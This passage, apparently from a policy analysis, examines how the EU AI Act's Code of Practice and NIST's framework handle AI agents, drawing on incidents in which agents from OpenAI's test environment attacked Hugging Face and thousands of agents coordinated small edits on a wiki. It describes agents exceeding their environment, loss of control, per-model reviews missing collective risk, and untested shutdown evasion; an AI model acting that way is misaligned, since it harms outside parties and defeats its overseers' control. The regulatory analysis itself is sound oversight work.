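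Enforcement could also provoke political retaliation from the US. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law. The Commission hasn't given this threat as a reason for restraint, but officials are probably taking it into account.

Replies to information requests, Model Reports and the full Frameworks are all confidential. The absence of a fine could mean that OpenAI and Anthropic complied, that the AI Office is still investigating, or that it found problems and settled them privately. The incidents don't prove a breach of Article 55(1) either, because a developer can assess its risks properly and still have an accident. Nor does a year without an accident prove that a developer met this duty.

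Public knowledge of the incidents also depends heavily on the companies. Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, complained that almost everything known about the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI, the company responsible. That became less true once Hugging Face published its own findings. Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts at the end of July. Hugging Face could describe what happened on its own servers, but only OpenAI could explain what had gone wrong inside its test environment.

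### How well the Code handles AI agents

All of these incidents involved agents, which were not the main focus of the AI Act's drafters. The legal analysis *Regulating AI Agents*, first published in March 2026, argues the Act assumes that an AI system has clear boundaries when deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is easy to define. Agents fit all three assumptions poorly because they use outside tools, adapt as they work, and often combine several companies' products.

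The analysis examines how the Act handles five problems that agents raise: unreliable performance, malicious misuse, privacy, fairness and human oversight. It finds the Act weak on all five, but notes that the Code has extensive requirements on cybersecurity and on misuse, to which the Act gives little attention. It also argues that providers have a lot of discretion, that responsibility is split between the AI Office and national authorities, and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise they need. These institutional criticisms apply to the Code as well.

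The events of the summer fit parts of this argument well. The Code's requirements on misuse would have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because no malicious user was involved. The Code also requires signatories to assess the relevant risk, loss of control, but they usually assess it for one model at a time. On DseWiki, each agent made fewer than five edits on average. A reviewer who looked at one agent's record might have seen nothing alarming, because the danger came from thousands of agents sharing what they had learned.

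*Regulating AI Agents* also argues that intermittent oversight is poorly suited to systems that act continuously. A signatory normally updates the Model Report for its most capable models every six months, whereas OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board in two days. The Code requires an earlier update if something undermines the case for a model's safety, but the signatory has to notice the problem first.

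NIST's framework has one advantage here: it covers whole AI systems in their setting, not only models. A developer that applied the Map function to its own test environment would have reason to consider what thousands of agents could do with a shared package manager. Under MANAGE 2.4, it would also prepare a way to shut the agents down, but NIST's guidance doesn't recommend testing whether they could evade that shutdown.
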